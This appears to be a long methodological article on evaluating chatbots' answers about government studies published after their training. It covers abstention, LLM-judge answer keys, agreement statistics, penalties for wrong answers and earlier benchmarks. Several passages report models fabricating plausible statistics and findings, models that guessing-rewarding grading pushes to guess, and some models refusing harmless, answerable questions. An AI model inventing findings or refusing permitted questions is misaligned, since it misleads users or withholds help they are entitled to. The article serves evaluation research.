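Anthropic's published system prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 provides a standard for good answers to this kind of question. In it, Anthropic asks the model to answer as a well-informed person from June 2026 would if talking to someone from today. About events that may have happened later, Anthropic writes that Claude "often can't know either way and says so". Graders can check for this along with the parts of the instruction already described, which are that the model should neither confirm nor deny what it can't check, give older information with a warning, point to web search, and not guess at figures.

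Of the constructed answers, the abstention with accurate background comes closest to meeting the criteria. Read literally, it could still break the rule against confirming or denying that the study exists, because "the new figures" implies that it does. This is harmless when the user has correctly named a real study, but with the invented study on marine navigation, it would encourage the user to look for something that doesn't exist. A chatbot that can't tell the two apart should therefore add "if it has been published". A plain abstention meets the most important points but leaves out the background and the suggestion to search, while a denial clearly breaks the rule.

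The instruction is less clear about forecasts. A well-informed person from June 2026 might well answer a question about a July report by saying what they would expect it to find, but the rule against guessing at figures suggests that Claude should not. The most sensible reading is probably that Claude may give a forecast only if it labels it as one and can name something to support it, such as Epoch AI's estimate.

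Under this standard, a judge should not reward an answer for a long disclaimer or apology. Anthropic asks for brief caveats and wants Claude to mention the cutoff only when it is relevant. A two-sentence answer can meet every point on the checklist.

The instruction only describes what Anthropic wants, and testers who send no system prompt leave it out. Testers can still use the checklist to grade any chatbot, because users of other companies' products have the same interests. They should report whether the model received such an instruction.

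### Is a bare "I don't know" good enough?

Control questions catch a chatbot that refuses everything, but a bare refusal can be unhelpful even when the model hasn't read the study. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) make a general version of this objection in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*. If every error counts as a hallucination, an unsure model can avoid hallucinating only by not answering, and it then withholds a good deal of true information, a loss they call a "utility tax". They would reserve "hallucination" for confident errors and have models express as much doubt as they internally have, which they call "faithful uncertainty".

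Their objection is convincing when a model partly remembers something. If it is fairly sure of the date of a battle, giving the date with a suitable caveat helps the user more than refusing. But a model that has not read the AISI study has no partial memory of the finding to share. If it only declines to answer, the user misses background, such as earlier estimates of the gap and where to look for the new one. That loss matters, particularly to someone who can't easily search, but it is much smaller than missing an answer that is probably right.

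Faithful uncertainty also doesn't give a model grounds for its claims. A common way to estimate a model's internal confidence is to ask it the same question many times and see how much the answers vary. A model could answer "four to eight months" every time because the study's title and the older reports all suggest it. By this measure it would be confident and could state the number without a caveat, but it would still have no grounds for saying that AISI had found it.

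A chatbot that offers background can get it wrong. Of the 64 abstentions that Jung and Gonen inspected by hand, 11 (17.2%) contained false or non-existent information. In one example, they asked Qwen 3 8B where the invented "Delta Air train crash" had happened. It said that no such event seemed to be well documented, but then described a Delta plane grounded in 2017 because of a train derailment near Atlanta's airport.

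The judge had classed all 64 answers as abstentions, so PhantomBench's hallucination rates leave these errors out, which could matter. If a model abstains on 80% of questions and fabricates on the other 20%, and 17.2% of its abstentions also contain something false, about a third of all its answers mislead the user in some way. But the sample is small, and even if the 64 answers were a random sample, the true share of abstentions containing something false could plausibly be anywhere between 10% and 28%.

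The rate for real studies could also be quite different. There is little true background to give about a train crash that never happened, but AISI has published plenty that a chatbot could accurately mention. Much of that material consists of similar numbers about similar gaps, which are easy to mix up, so the tester should check background as carefully as findings. An abstention with accurate background is better than a bare one, and a bare one is better than one with invented details.

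### What the judge needs in front of it

With hundreds of answers to grade, most testers will use an LLM judge, which may not have read the study either. Without help, it could reject a correct answer because it doesn't recognize GLM-5.2, or accept an invented finding because it sounds plausible.

The judge in LLMLagBench was DeepSeek-V3-0324, whose knowledge ends around July 2024 by the benchmark's own measurements, although the questions continue into 2025. It could grade the later answers because Pęzik and colleagues gave it a reference answer to each question. They had it rate factual accuracy, relevance and agreement with the reference answer, but used only the agreement rating. This is sensible, since a judge cannot independently verify a claim about an unfamiliar event.

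For a government study, the reference answer has to cover more than the headline. Part of an answer key for the AISI study could look like this:

| Finding | Entry in the key | Similar claims to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Overall lag | 4 to 7 months | Four months (The Decoder's headline), five to seven months (Strait in June), four to eight months (*Frontier AI Trends Report*) |
| Trend | Narrowing, from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025 | Widening slightly (Epoch AI, on general ability) |
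| Open models tested | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Kimi K3, which AISI tested later |
| Cost of a full-length cyber range attempt | About $85 for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is its cost per task in a different comparison |

Each entry in the key needs its context because the study can give more than one cost for the same model. AISI also compared what pairs of models cost on tasks that both solved every time. On those tasks, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task against $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 against $12.50 for Opus 4.5. A chatbot that has read the study could answer $0.28 or $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, depending on how it understood the question, and a judge whose key contained only $1.19 would mark $0.28 as wrong.

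The judge should compare the answer with the key one claim at a time. Take the constructed answer "AISI tested GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 on 70 tasks and found them 4 to 7 months behind closed models, a gap that has widened since 2025." It makes five claims that the judge can check:

- AISI tested GLM-5.2 (supported).
- AISI tested Kimi K3 (contradicted, since AISI had only announced that test).
- The test used 70 tasks (supported).
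- The lag was 4 to 7 months (supported).
- The gap has widened (contradicted).

A judge that gave one overall grade would probably call this answer partly correct, and that grade would hide the fact that the answer gets the trend backwards. The judge should give no credit for facts that the question supplied, such as the name of the institute.

Claims that match nothing in the key may be inventions or details that the tester left out. For example, the key may list 70 tasks for AISI's study, but according to a footnote, AISI also ran its full set of 96 with a higher limit on the amount of text per task, and each open model still matched the same closed ones. A chatbot's claim that AISI used 96 tasks could therefore seem to conflict with the key. The judge should have the text of the study as well as the key, and a third verdict, "not found", for claims that it can neither support nor contradict,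 so that a person can look them up.

The answer key can also mislead a judge that is deciding whether an answer abstains. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* gives its judge the true answer and a guideline that refusing to answer may be inappropriate when the true answer is concrete. For an unread study, the key always contains a concrete answer, but abstaining is still right. Grading in two passes is safer. In the first, the judge sees only the question and the chatbot's answer, and decides whether the chatbot abstains, hedges, denies the study or states a finding. In the second, the judge also receives the key and the study, and checks the claims. If an answer abstains in the first pass and contains a contradicted claim in the second, it is an abstention followed by invented detail.

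### Judges with a faulty record

A judge that works from a key can repeat the key's mistakes. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested a similar problem using RFCs, the numbered documents that set out technical standards for the internet. A newer RFC sometimes replaces an older one, and the publisher keeps an index of these replacements. The researchers drew 48 replacements and wrote answers that cited the older document as though it were still in force. The judge had to detect the replacement.

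Each judge always saw the titles, dates and summaries of both documents, but the researchers had removed any sentence saying that one replaced the other. In some versions, the judge also saw a line from a record of replacements. When the record was correct, all four judges caught at least 47 of the 48 errors, as a simple lookup would have done. The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 outdated documents as in force. The table shows how many of those 24 errors each judge caught.

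| Judge | Texts alone | With the faulty record | Faulty record labelled as an unverified note | Faulty record with a warning that it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Gemini caught 23 of the 24 errors when it had only the two texts. With the faulty record added, it caught one and accepted the other 23 wrong answers without objection. Changing the line in the record from "in force" to "no replacement recorded", which is literally true, helped little. Gemini then caught six errors, and Gemma still caught none.

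With a warning, every judge except Gemma again caught most of the errors it had started missing, but false alarms also returned. The researchers had included 48 correct answers citing older documents that a newer one had updated without replacing. GPT-5.5 wrongly objected to eight of these with the texts alone, to none with the faulty record, which was correct about these documents, and to eight again when the warning was added. Shah and colleagues conclude that the warning mostly made the judges go back to relying on the texts, rather than weigh the texts against the record.

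The judge also receives an answer key as authoritative, so the result is relevant to grading answers about government studies. If an agency corrects a figure and the tester forgets to update the key, the judge may accept the old figure even when it also has the corrected report. The experiment tested only one kind of error in one collection of technical documents, and the researchers do not claim that LLM judges in general behave this way. They cite another study in which judges often ignored a wrong reference answer. They also did not test the opposite mistake, in which a judge calls a true claim invented because the key doesn't mention it. That mistake may be more common when the answer is about a study the model has not read.

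A tester can easily check whether their own judge has the same problem by deleting a few entries from the key, leaving the full study in place, and grading the same answers again. If the grades for claims about the deleted entries change, the judge is relying on the key instead of the study.

The experiment also supports asking the judge for reasons. Shah and colleagues counted an error as caught only if the judge said that a newer document had replaced the cited one. When Gemini had only the texts, it objected to 22 of 48 correct answers that cited the current document, but never on the grounds that the document was out of date. Counting every objection would have made Gemini look far worse at this task than it was. A judge that calls an answer about the AISI study wrong should likewise name the claim and the entry or passage that contradicts it.

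### Checking the judge against people

Before trusting a judge with hundreds of answers, the tester should have people grade some of the same answers and compare the results. The percentage of matching grades can be misleading. If 90% of answers are abstentions, a judge that calls everything an abstention will agree with a human 90% of the time. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

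kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In the 90% example, chance agreement is also 90%, so kappa is 0.

*Beyond Case Law* (2026), which tested answers to questions about statutes, provides an example of how to calculate kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. Its LLM judge and human graders agreed on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers. The judge marked 62.1% of the answers correct, and the humans marked 72% correct. By chance, they would both mark an answer correct 0.621 × 0.72 = 44.7% of the time and both mark it incorrect 0.379 × 0.28 = 10.6% of the time, so they would agree 55.3% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.883 − 0.553) / (1 − 0.553), or about 0.74. The two human graders agreed with each other more closely, with a kappa of 0.88. They were not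 legal specialists, but they had the official answer to each question and the relevant documents, as people grading answers about a government study would.

For LLMLagBench, Pęzik and colleagues compared their judge with two human annotators on 500 questions and found kappas of 0.81 and 0.83. If the judge and an annotator each gave the scores 0, 1 and 2 equally often, they would agree by chance a third of the time, and a kappa of 0.81 would mean that they gave the same score to about 87% of answers. The researchers chose the judge's randomness setting to get the highest agreement, so the kappas may be slightly too high.

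Agreement between humans is a useful yardstick for such figures. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports kappas between 0.77 and 0.84 for LLM judges on three kinds of score, compared with 0.62 to 0.91 for pairs of human experts. LLMLagBench's judge would fall well within that human range, but comparing a short answer with a reference should be easier than judging a scientific law.

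Kappa also doesn't show whether a judge's mistakes favour one side. The judge in *Beyond Case Law* marked 10.8% of answers incorrect that the humans accepted, often because they were true but underspecified, and accepted only 0.9% that the humans marked incorrect. As a result, GPT-4o's score was ten points too low. The judge in *AgentAbstain* disagreed with the majority of three human annotators on only 4 of 200 answers, but in all four cases it labelled the answer an abstention and the majority did not. In a test of unread studies, a judge with this bias would make models look more cautious than they are. The tester should therefore publish a table showing which labels the judge confuses with which.

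*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) summarises evidence that LLM judges recognise and favour their own text, and that a judge can grade very consistently without agreeing with people. Jung and Gonen used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge answers from several models, including its own. On a check of 120 answers, it agreed with four people about as well as they agreed with one another, but 120 answers are too few to rule out a small bias towards its own answers. A tester can reduce this risk by using a judge from a developer whose models are not in the test, or several judges from different developers.

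A random sample for human grading may contain very few of the rarer kinds of answer. If 1% of answers are denials, a random sample of 200 will contain about two, too few to show whether the judge can recognise them. The human graders should therefore also read every answer the judge labelled a denial or a substitution, and a larger share of those it labelled abstentions, because some of these may contain invented details. They should grade without seeing the judge's labels.

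### Dating the answer key

A correct answer can become wrong after the tester has written the key. Statistics offices routinely revise their figures for growth and employment as more data arrive, and agencies correct errors in published reports. Suppose a statistics office reports growth of 0.3% in July and revises it to 0.1% in September. A chatbot with web search that answers "0.3%" in August is right, but the same answer in October is out of date. If the key doesn't include dates, the judge can't tell the correct answer from the outdated one.

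Shah and colleagues' experiment included such pairs, in which the same answer was correct on one date and wrong on a later one. In a pilot, a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 32B, flagged nearly every old document. It flagged 42 of 48 outdated citations, but also 43 of the 48 that had been correct on the date in question. Adding two worked examples to the prompt, one showing a correct answer, reduced those false alarms from 43 to five. A tester who expects revisions should first try a few such pairs on the judge.

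The AISI study also contains claims that were true only for a time. AISI called GLM-5.2 the most cyber-capable open-weight model "at time of testing". The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 has since overtaken it in an evaluation that used ExploitBench, a test built on 41 vulnerabilities in part of Google's Chrome browser. A chatbot that names Kimi K3 when asked about the July study has given a finding from the wrong evaluation, but Kimi K3 is the better answer if the user asks only which open-weight model AISI has found to be best at hacking. The cost estimates also apply only to the time of the study, because AISI based them on the prices developers were then advertising.

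The answer key should identify the exact study by title, publisher, publication date, and any version number or correction notice. Web pages can change without notice, so the tester should save a copy of the study and record the date. Shah and colleagues did this for the RFC index and also recorded its hash, a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if the contents are altered. When an agency revises a figure, the tester should add the new value with its date and keep the old one. If an answer gives the old figure, the judge can then label the answer outdated, which is a much milder fault than fabrication.

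People should write the answer key from the study itself, not from news coverage. An AI system can help draft it, but someone has to check every entry. Shah and colleagues first developed their test on India's rooftop solar rules, using an answer key that an AI assistant had helped draft. The key failed their quality checks, and they left that part out of their main results.

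## Scoring wrong answers against admissions of ignorance

The way a tester combines the labels into a score can determine which chatbot ranks higher. The simplest scores use three outcomes. A right answer gives the study's finding. A wrong answer misleads the user about the study through fabrication, substitution, denial or an invented detail after an abstention. An abstention gives no finding and nothing false.

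Suppose a tester asks two models, A and B, 100 questions about unread studies and 100 control questions. These results are constructed:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, unread studies | 5 | 15 | 80 |
| Model B, unread studies | 15 | 75 | 10 |
| Model A, control studies | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| Model B, control studies | 80 | 18 | 2 |

Three measures describe these results:

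- Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model gets right. It is 32.5% for A (65 of 200) and 47.5% for B (95 of 200).
- The abstention rate is the share of all questions on which a model abstains, 55% for A and 6% for B.
- The share of non-correct answers that are wrong is the number of wrong answers divided by wrong answers plus abstentions. It is 19% for A (25 of 135) and 89% for B (93 of 105).

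The last measure shows what a model does when it fails to give the right answer, but it can mislead on its own. A model with 198 right answers, two wrong ones and no abstentions would score 100%, worse than B. It therefore helps to also report wrong answers as a share of all questions, which is 12.5% for A and 46.5% for B.

Accuracy can't substitute for the other measures. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that for several leading models, accuracy was not positively correlated with hallucination rates or with how well the models' confidence matched their results. Combined scores don't necessarily solve the problem either. Yona and colleagues mention F1, the harmonic mean of accuracy and attempted accuracy, which is the share of attempted answers that are right. A harmonic mean stays closer to the lower of the two numbers. Although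 attempted accuracy is 72% for A and 51% for B, B scores higher on F1, by 49% to 45%.

### Why guessing wins under right-or-wrong grading

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most tests of language models reward guessing. Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer scores one point and anything else scores zero. If a model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing scores p points on average and abstaining scores zero, so guessing is better even when the chance of being right is 1%. They state as a formal result that abstaining is never the best response, whatever a test-taker believes about the correct answer.

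Their illustration also has a model A, which signals uncertainty correctly and never hallucinates, and a model B, which is similar but guesses whenever it is unsure. B scores higher. In the constructed example above, A also makes mistakes, but B scores higher under right-or-wrong grading for the same reason.

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks. Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point rubric that allows partial credit, though an admission of ignorance may still earn less than a fair answer containing hallucinations. The researchers therefore doubt that more hallucination tests will achieve much while the main leaderboards keep rewarding guesses.

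In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the paper he co-wrote, Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical". This affects the claim that grading has shaped how models behave, which needs evidence about training, but not the claim about scores, which is arithmetic. The four researchers have since blamed accuracy scores directly in the title of an article for *Nature*, which a Georgia Tech notice, *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations*, described as upcoming.

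OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that better models will not make the issue go away, because some real-world questions are unanswerable and accuracy will therefore never reach 100%, but that a model can always abstain. Questions about unread studies are a clear example of unanswerable questions, since making a model larger does not add those studies to its training data.

### A penalty for wrong answers

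Some exams deduct points for wrong answers to discourage guessing. Kalai and colleagues list several Indian exams, including the JEE and NEET, as well as earlier versions of the SAT and GRE in the United States. They propose scoring language models the same way, with an instruction in each question to answer only if the model's confidence is above a stated threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points.

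The formula follows from the break-even point. Call the penalty c. A guess with probability p of being right earns, on average,

p − (1 − p) × c

This is above zero only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). For guessing to start paying at exactly the threshold t, the tester needs t = c/(1 + c), and solving for c gives

c = t/(1 − t)

A threshold of 50% therefore means a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 90% means a penalty of 9. With a threshold of zero there is no penalty, which is ordinary right-or-wrong grading. (For a threshold of 75% the paper prints a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 belongs to a threshold of two thirds.)

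The next table applies this to all 200 questions in the constructed example. It also includes a model that always abstains.

| Threshold | Penalty | Model A | Model B | Always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 65 | 95 | 0 |
| 0.31 | 0.44 | 54 | 54 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 40 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −10 | −184 | 0 |

B leads by 95 to 65 without a penalty, and A leads by 40 to 2 with a penalty of 1. The order flips at a penalty of about 0.44, where 65 − 25c equals 95 − 93c. The matching threshold is 31% because B attempts 98 more questions than A and gets 30 more right, so about 31% of its extra answers are right. Those answers are useful to someone who accepts a 20% chance of being right, but not to someone who wants at least an even chance.

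A lucky guess about an unread study arguably shouldn't earn a point, because the model has no grounds for it. If the tester scores such guesses as zero, A's total without a penalty falls to 60 and B's to 80, and A and B switch places at a lower penalty, about 0.29.

### Who chooses the penalty?

If a test hides its penalty for wrong answers, the tester's choice of penalty can decide whether a cautious or a bold model wins. Kalai and colleagues accept that the penalty would ideally reflect the harm a mistake does, but consider this impractical because the harm varies too much between uses. They propose stating the confidence threshold for answering in the question. A model can then adjust how often it abstains, so even an arbitrary threshold is fair, and one model could be the best at every threshold.

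Stating a confidence threshold in the prompt works only if models can adjust to it. Kalai and colleagues say that existing models may or may not be able to. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that an earlier attempt to train models to follow such thresholds did not make them behave differently at different thresholds, though the paper's own method is meant to succeed. A tester can check by asking the same questions with thresholds of 50% and 90%. A model that abstains equally often both times is not following the instruction.

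Hardly anyone who asks a chatbot what AISI found will specify a confidence threshold, so the tester has to judge how harmful a mistake would be and set the penalty accordingly. A false finding that ends up in a briefing can do real damage, while an "I don't know" usually means the user has to search, so a penalty of at least 1 seems reasonable for government studies. Someone who checks every answer against the study anyway could justify a lower penalty. The tester can report scores for several penalties and say where the ranking changes, so that readers can apply their own judgement.

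Weights can have odd consequences that are easy to miss. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, wrote 3,000 questions that models should not be able to answer from memory or from the document supplied. A quarter of them are about invented things, a quarter about events after the models' cutoffs, a quarter about very obscure facts, and a quarter about documents with the answer blacked out. Their overall score has three parts:

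- the share of answers that abstain or hedge (weight 0.30)
- the share that are not unqualified and wrong (weight 0.45)
- how closely stated confidence matches correctness when the model does answer (weight 0.25)

Leaving confidence aside, an abstention scores 0.75, a correct unqualified answer 0.45 and a wrong answer 0, so even a model certain to be right would score higher by abstaining. That is defensible for questions chosen because models shouldn't know the answers, but it would be a bad way to score control questions. Şenol and colleagues acknowledge that the weighting is a value judgement. They fixed the weights in advance and report the three parts of the score separately.

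Another complaint is that three outcomes are too few. Giving AISI's lag as four months instead of 4 to 7 is less harmful than saying the gap is widening, yet both errors get the same penalty. Kalai and colleagues concede this, calling their scheme a "false trichotomy", but reply that it at least lets a model admit ignorance. For a study with a detailed answer key, the tester can do better by scoring each claim separately. The tester can also calculate the scores twice, counting hedged guesses first as abstentions and then as answers. If A and B swap ranks, the result depends mostly on how the tester treats hedging.

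### What caution costs

On the unread studies alone, with a penalty of 1, A scores −10 and B scores −60. The model that always abstains scores 0, which beats both. It also does perfectly on the share of non-correct answers that are wrong, because it gives no wrong answers. With the control questions included, it still scores 0, while A scores 40.

B gets 80 of the control questions right against A's 60, and at a penalty of 1 it leads by 62 to 50. It stays ahead on these questions until the penalty reaches 2.5, but on the unread studies it loses its lead at 0.17. The combined result therefore depends on the mix of questions. If nine in ten questions were about studies the models had read, B would lead until a penalty of about 1.44. Nobody knows the real mix of users' questions, so it is safer to publish the two sets of results separately as well as together.

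Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured both kinds of mistake in ten fairly small open models: declining a question that has an answer (a false abstention) and answering one that doesn't (a false commitment). In the constructed example, A has 30% false abstentions and 20% false commitments, compared with 2% and 90% for B. A correctly chooses whether to answer or abstain on 150 of the 200 questions, and B on 108. This count ignores whether the answers are right, so B gets credit for attempting the 18 control questions it got wrong.

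Models sometimes abstain unnecessarily in practice. In *Know2Guess*, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models from three older families on 1,200 questions, only some of which the models were expected to answer. Even the best model had difficulty with the answerable questions, and models still refused some harmless questions.

Abstaining on a control question isn't always a mistake, though, because A may have read the study but learned the detail badly. Meng and colleagues also ran their questions with prompts that didn't allow abstaining, and a tester could do the same with the 30 questions A declined. If A then got 20 right and 10 wrong, abstaining had lowered its score by 10 points at a penalty of 1 per wrong answer, and had made no difference at a penalty of 2.

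Şenol and colleagues used another kind of control, putting the blacked-out words back into the documents and asking again. The models answered almost perfectly, so their earlier abstentions were not due to an inability to read the documents. The same check works for the AISI study. If a chatbot abstains when asked from memory but answers correctly with the study pasted into the conversation, it abstained because the text was missing. This control can't show whether the chatbot would recall a study it had read, so the control studies are still needed.

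When a model withholds answers it is unsure of, the number of right answers it has to give up depends on how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Yona and colleagues measure this with AUROC, the probability that a model's confidence is higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In their simulation, a model with an AUROC of 0.71 had to discard 52% of its right answers to reduce its error rate from 25% to 5%. At 0.85, near the top of the range they found in published work on factual questions, it still had to discard about 28%. The share discarded fell below 5% only at 0.95 or above.

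Those figures don't apply directly to unread studies, because abstaining on them loses few right answers. In Şenol and colleagues' test, only 4.8% of the answers about events after the cutoff were both unqualified and correct. Abstaining loses more right answers when a model cannot tell an unread study from one it has read and abstains on both. A publication date in the question should help the model tell them apart, but knowing a lot about the subject may make this harder. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a small model that has seen no Māori text and simply declines to answer, while a model that knows some Māori has to judge how likely its answer is to be right. A model that knows Epoch AI's estimates and AISI's earlier report has to make the same judgment when someone asks about the July study.

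Yona and colleagues recommend plotting the whole trade-off between keeping right answers and removing wrong ones, instead of reporting one point on it. The tester asks for a confidence figure with each answer, discards answers below a threshold, and records how many right and wrong ones remain as the threshold rises. An improved model keeps more right answers at the same error rate, while one that has only become more cautious moves along its old curve.

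This calculation should exclude confidence figures attached to abstentions. Şenol and colleagues told models to report a confidence of 0 when they gave no answer. In the median model, only about 36% of abstentions came with a 0. Some models gave figures such as 95% to 98%, which probably measured confidence in the decision to abstain.

### How far chance could move the result

B gave wrong answers to 75 of the 100 questions about unread studies. Another 100 questions of the same kind would give a slightly different number. The usual estimate of this uncertainty is

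margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the observed share and n is the number of questions. With 0.75 and 100, the margin is about 8.5 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 66% to 83%. The formula fails at the extremes. For a model with no wrong answers, it gives a margin of zero, but no errors in 100 questions is still compatible with a true error rate of about 3%.

The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent, and questions about the same study usually aren't. A model that invents AISI's headline finding will probably invent the trend and the cost as well. If each study has m questions and the correlation between their results is r, then n questions are worth only

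n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent ones. Suppose the 100 questions cover 20 studies, with five questions each and a correlation of 0.5. The divisor is 3, so they are worth about 33 independent questions, and the interval for B widens to between 60% and 90%. Writing more questions about the same 20 studies barely helps, because at this correlation they can never be worth more than 40. One question on each of 100 studies would be worth the full 100. Repeated answers to the same question are even more alike, so they say a lot about how a model varies on that question and very little about other studies.

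This can change the conclusion about A and B. At a penalty of 1, A leads by 38 points. If all 200 questions were independent, and the two models' results were independent of each other, the 95% interval for that lead would run from about 12 to 64 points. With five questions per study and a correlation of 0.5 within each study for both models, it runs from about −7 to 83, so the tester can't be confident that A is ahead. Comparing the models question by question would probably narrow this interval, because the same questions tend to be hard for both.

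The tester can estimate the score's uncertainty without knowing the correlation by using a bootstrap, which means drawing a new sample from the results, with repeats allowed, recalculating the score, and doing this thousands of times. The middle 95% of these scores form the interval. Each draw should take whole studies, with all their questions, so that related answers stay together.

Şenol and colleagues bootstrapped their 3,000 questions, resampling separately within each of 20 subject groups. Their top model scored 0.813 (interval 0.800 to 0.826) and the second scored 0.804 (0.789 to 0.819). Even with that many questions, it isn't clear which model is better.

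### What to report

Şenol and colleagues set a good example for reporting because they account for what went wrong. Of the 21 models they registered, 15 completed the test and they ranked 14. They left out Gemini 2.5 Pro because a third of its answers broke off mid-sentence, so it could have placed anywhere from sixth to fifteenth. Two people also labelled 560 answers without seeing the automatic labels and disagreed on 25. The automatic labels exaggerated the differences between models compared with the human labels, and the researchers warn readers about this.

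A report on unread government studies should give at least the following:

- the exact model versions, the dates and the test conditions, including any penalty stated in the prompt
- the number of studies and questions per study, with the evidence that the models had or had not read each study
- the numbers of right, wrong and abstaining answers, separately for unread and control studies, with lucky guesses and hedged answers marked
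- the scores at several penalties, including zero, and the penalty at which any two models change places
- 95% intervals that treat questions about the same study as related
- how often the judge agreed with people, and which kinds of answer it tended to mislabel
- every model, question and answer that the tester left out, with the reason

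## What models do when they answer from memory

No published work seems to have tested chatbots on the findings of government studies they had not read, but some tests come fairly close. Two used official statistics, one used German laws that had changed since the models were trained, and others used UK government guidance, recent news or invented names.

### Official statistics

The closest test comes from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026) warn in *StatGPT* that general-purpose chatbots often give plausible but wrong numbers for official statistics. In one experiment, described in a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist, *statgpt the dangers of asking ai about statistics* (2026), they gave ChatGPT the same prompt 25 times, asking for a table of G7 growth rates from 2018 to 2025 based on the latest issue of the IMF's *World Economic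 Outlook*.

| Set-up | Prompts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation | 10 | 34% |
| A new conversation each time | 10 | 17% |
| One conversation, with the latest issue loaded | 5 | 14% |

Each table should contain 56 growth rates. The percentages must be based on something smaller than whole tables, such as single growth rates or countries, because the share of perfect tables out of ten could only be a multiple of 10%.

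The 17% is the most informative figure because the 34% and the 14% each come from a single conversation. Within one conversation, ChatGPT can copy the table it produced a minute earlier, so ten answers may provide little more evidence than one. This also makes it hard to say whether loading the report lowered accuracy. But loading it clearly didn't ensure correct answers, even though the report contained the right figures.

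Most of the growth rates were not new, either. The IMF had published figures for 2018 in many earlier issues, and it revises them. So ChatGPT could have taken a wrong figure for 2018 from an old issue or made it up, and the percentages don't show which. Conversable Economist also does not make clear whether ChatGPT searched the web, so some of the answers may not have come from memory.

A smaller experiment does test memory alone. For the Market Research Society's *Inaccuracies of Generative AI based Search tools for extracting data* (2025), Jaan Nellis and Peter Furness asked a range of chatbots how much UK GDP had changed in each quarter of 1973. Most could search the web, but they also ran Meta's Llama offline and asked it the same question four times in a row.

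| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office for National Statistics | 4.9% | 0.2% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| Llama, first answer | 0.5% | −0.4% | −0.7% | 0.6% |
| Llama, second answer | −1.5% | 0.8% | 1.9% | −0.9% |
| Llama, third answer | −0.8% | 0.4% | −1.5% | 3.6% |
| Llama, fourth answer | −0.7% | 0.5% | −1.9% | 2.8% |

All 16 of Llama's figures are wrong, and for every quarter some of its answers show the economy growing and others show it shrinking. Yet each set of growth rates looks believable on its own. An offline DeepSeek model also produced four wrong figures, which Nellis and Furness recorded as examples only. That label makes the figures more honest, but they could still mislead readers if someone copied them without it.

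A single question can't show how often models make up numbers. A quick check is to ask the question again and see whether the numbers change. If they do, the model is probably making them up, though getting the same numbers again is little evidence that they are real.

Official statistics can also be revised decades later. For 1973, Nellis and Furness found two pages on the statistics office's website with different numbers for what seemed to be the same measure, apparently because the office had revised the figures for the first two quarters sometime between 2018 and 2025.

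### Laws that changed after the cutoff

*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tested models on German statutes that had changed since the models were trained. In one example, a tenant emails his landlord in February 2025 to object to an eviction notice. The landlord replies that the objection is invalid without a handwritten signature. That was true before 1 January 2025, but an email has been enough since then.

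To write such questions, they looked for paragraphs with a new version from after 1 November 2024 and had Gemini 3 Pro invent a case whose outcome depended on the change. Two senior law students and a lawyer then checked the results and rejected, among others, cases with the same outcome under the old and new law. This left 115 questions, which the researchers put to two models whose training data ended before November 2024. Another model graded each answer from 0 to 1 on several criteria, and the table shows how many answers got full marks.

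| Out of 115 | ChatGPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Right conclusion | 46 | 28 |
| Right version of the law | 16 | 6 |
| Right reasoning | 0 | 0 |
| Refused to answer | 0 | 22 |

The models did better on reasoning than the zeros suggest. With partial credit, ChatGPT-5.1 averaged about 0.2 on reasoning and on choosing the right version of the law, and Claude averaged about 0.1. Full marks for reasoning were also hard to get, since the models earned them only about half the time even when the researchers supplied the correct legal text.

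The first two rows show that ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right conclusion 46 times but fully applied the right version of the law only 16 times, so at least 30 of its correct conclusions lacked proper grounds. A tester who checked only the conclusions would have given it credit for all 46.

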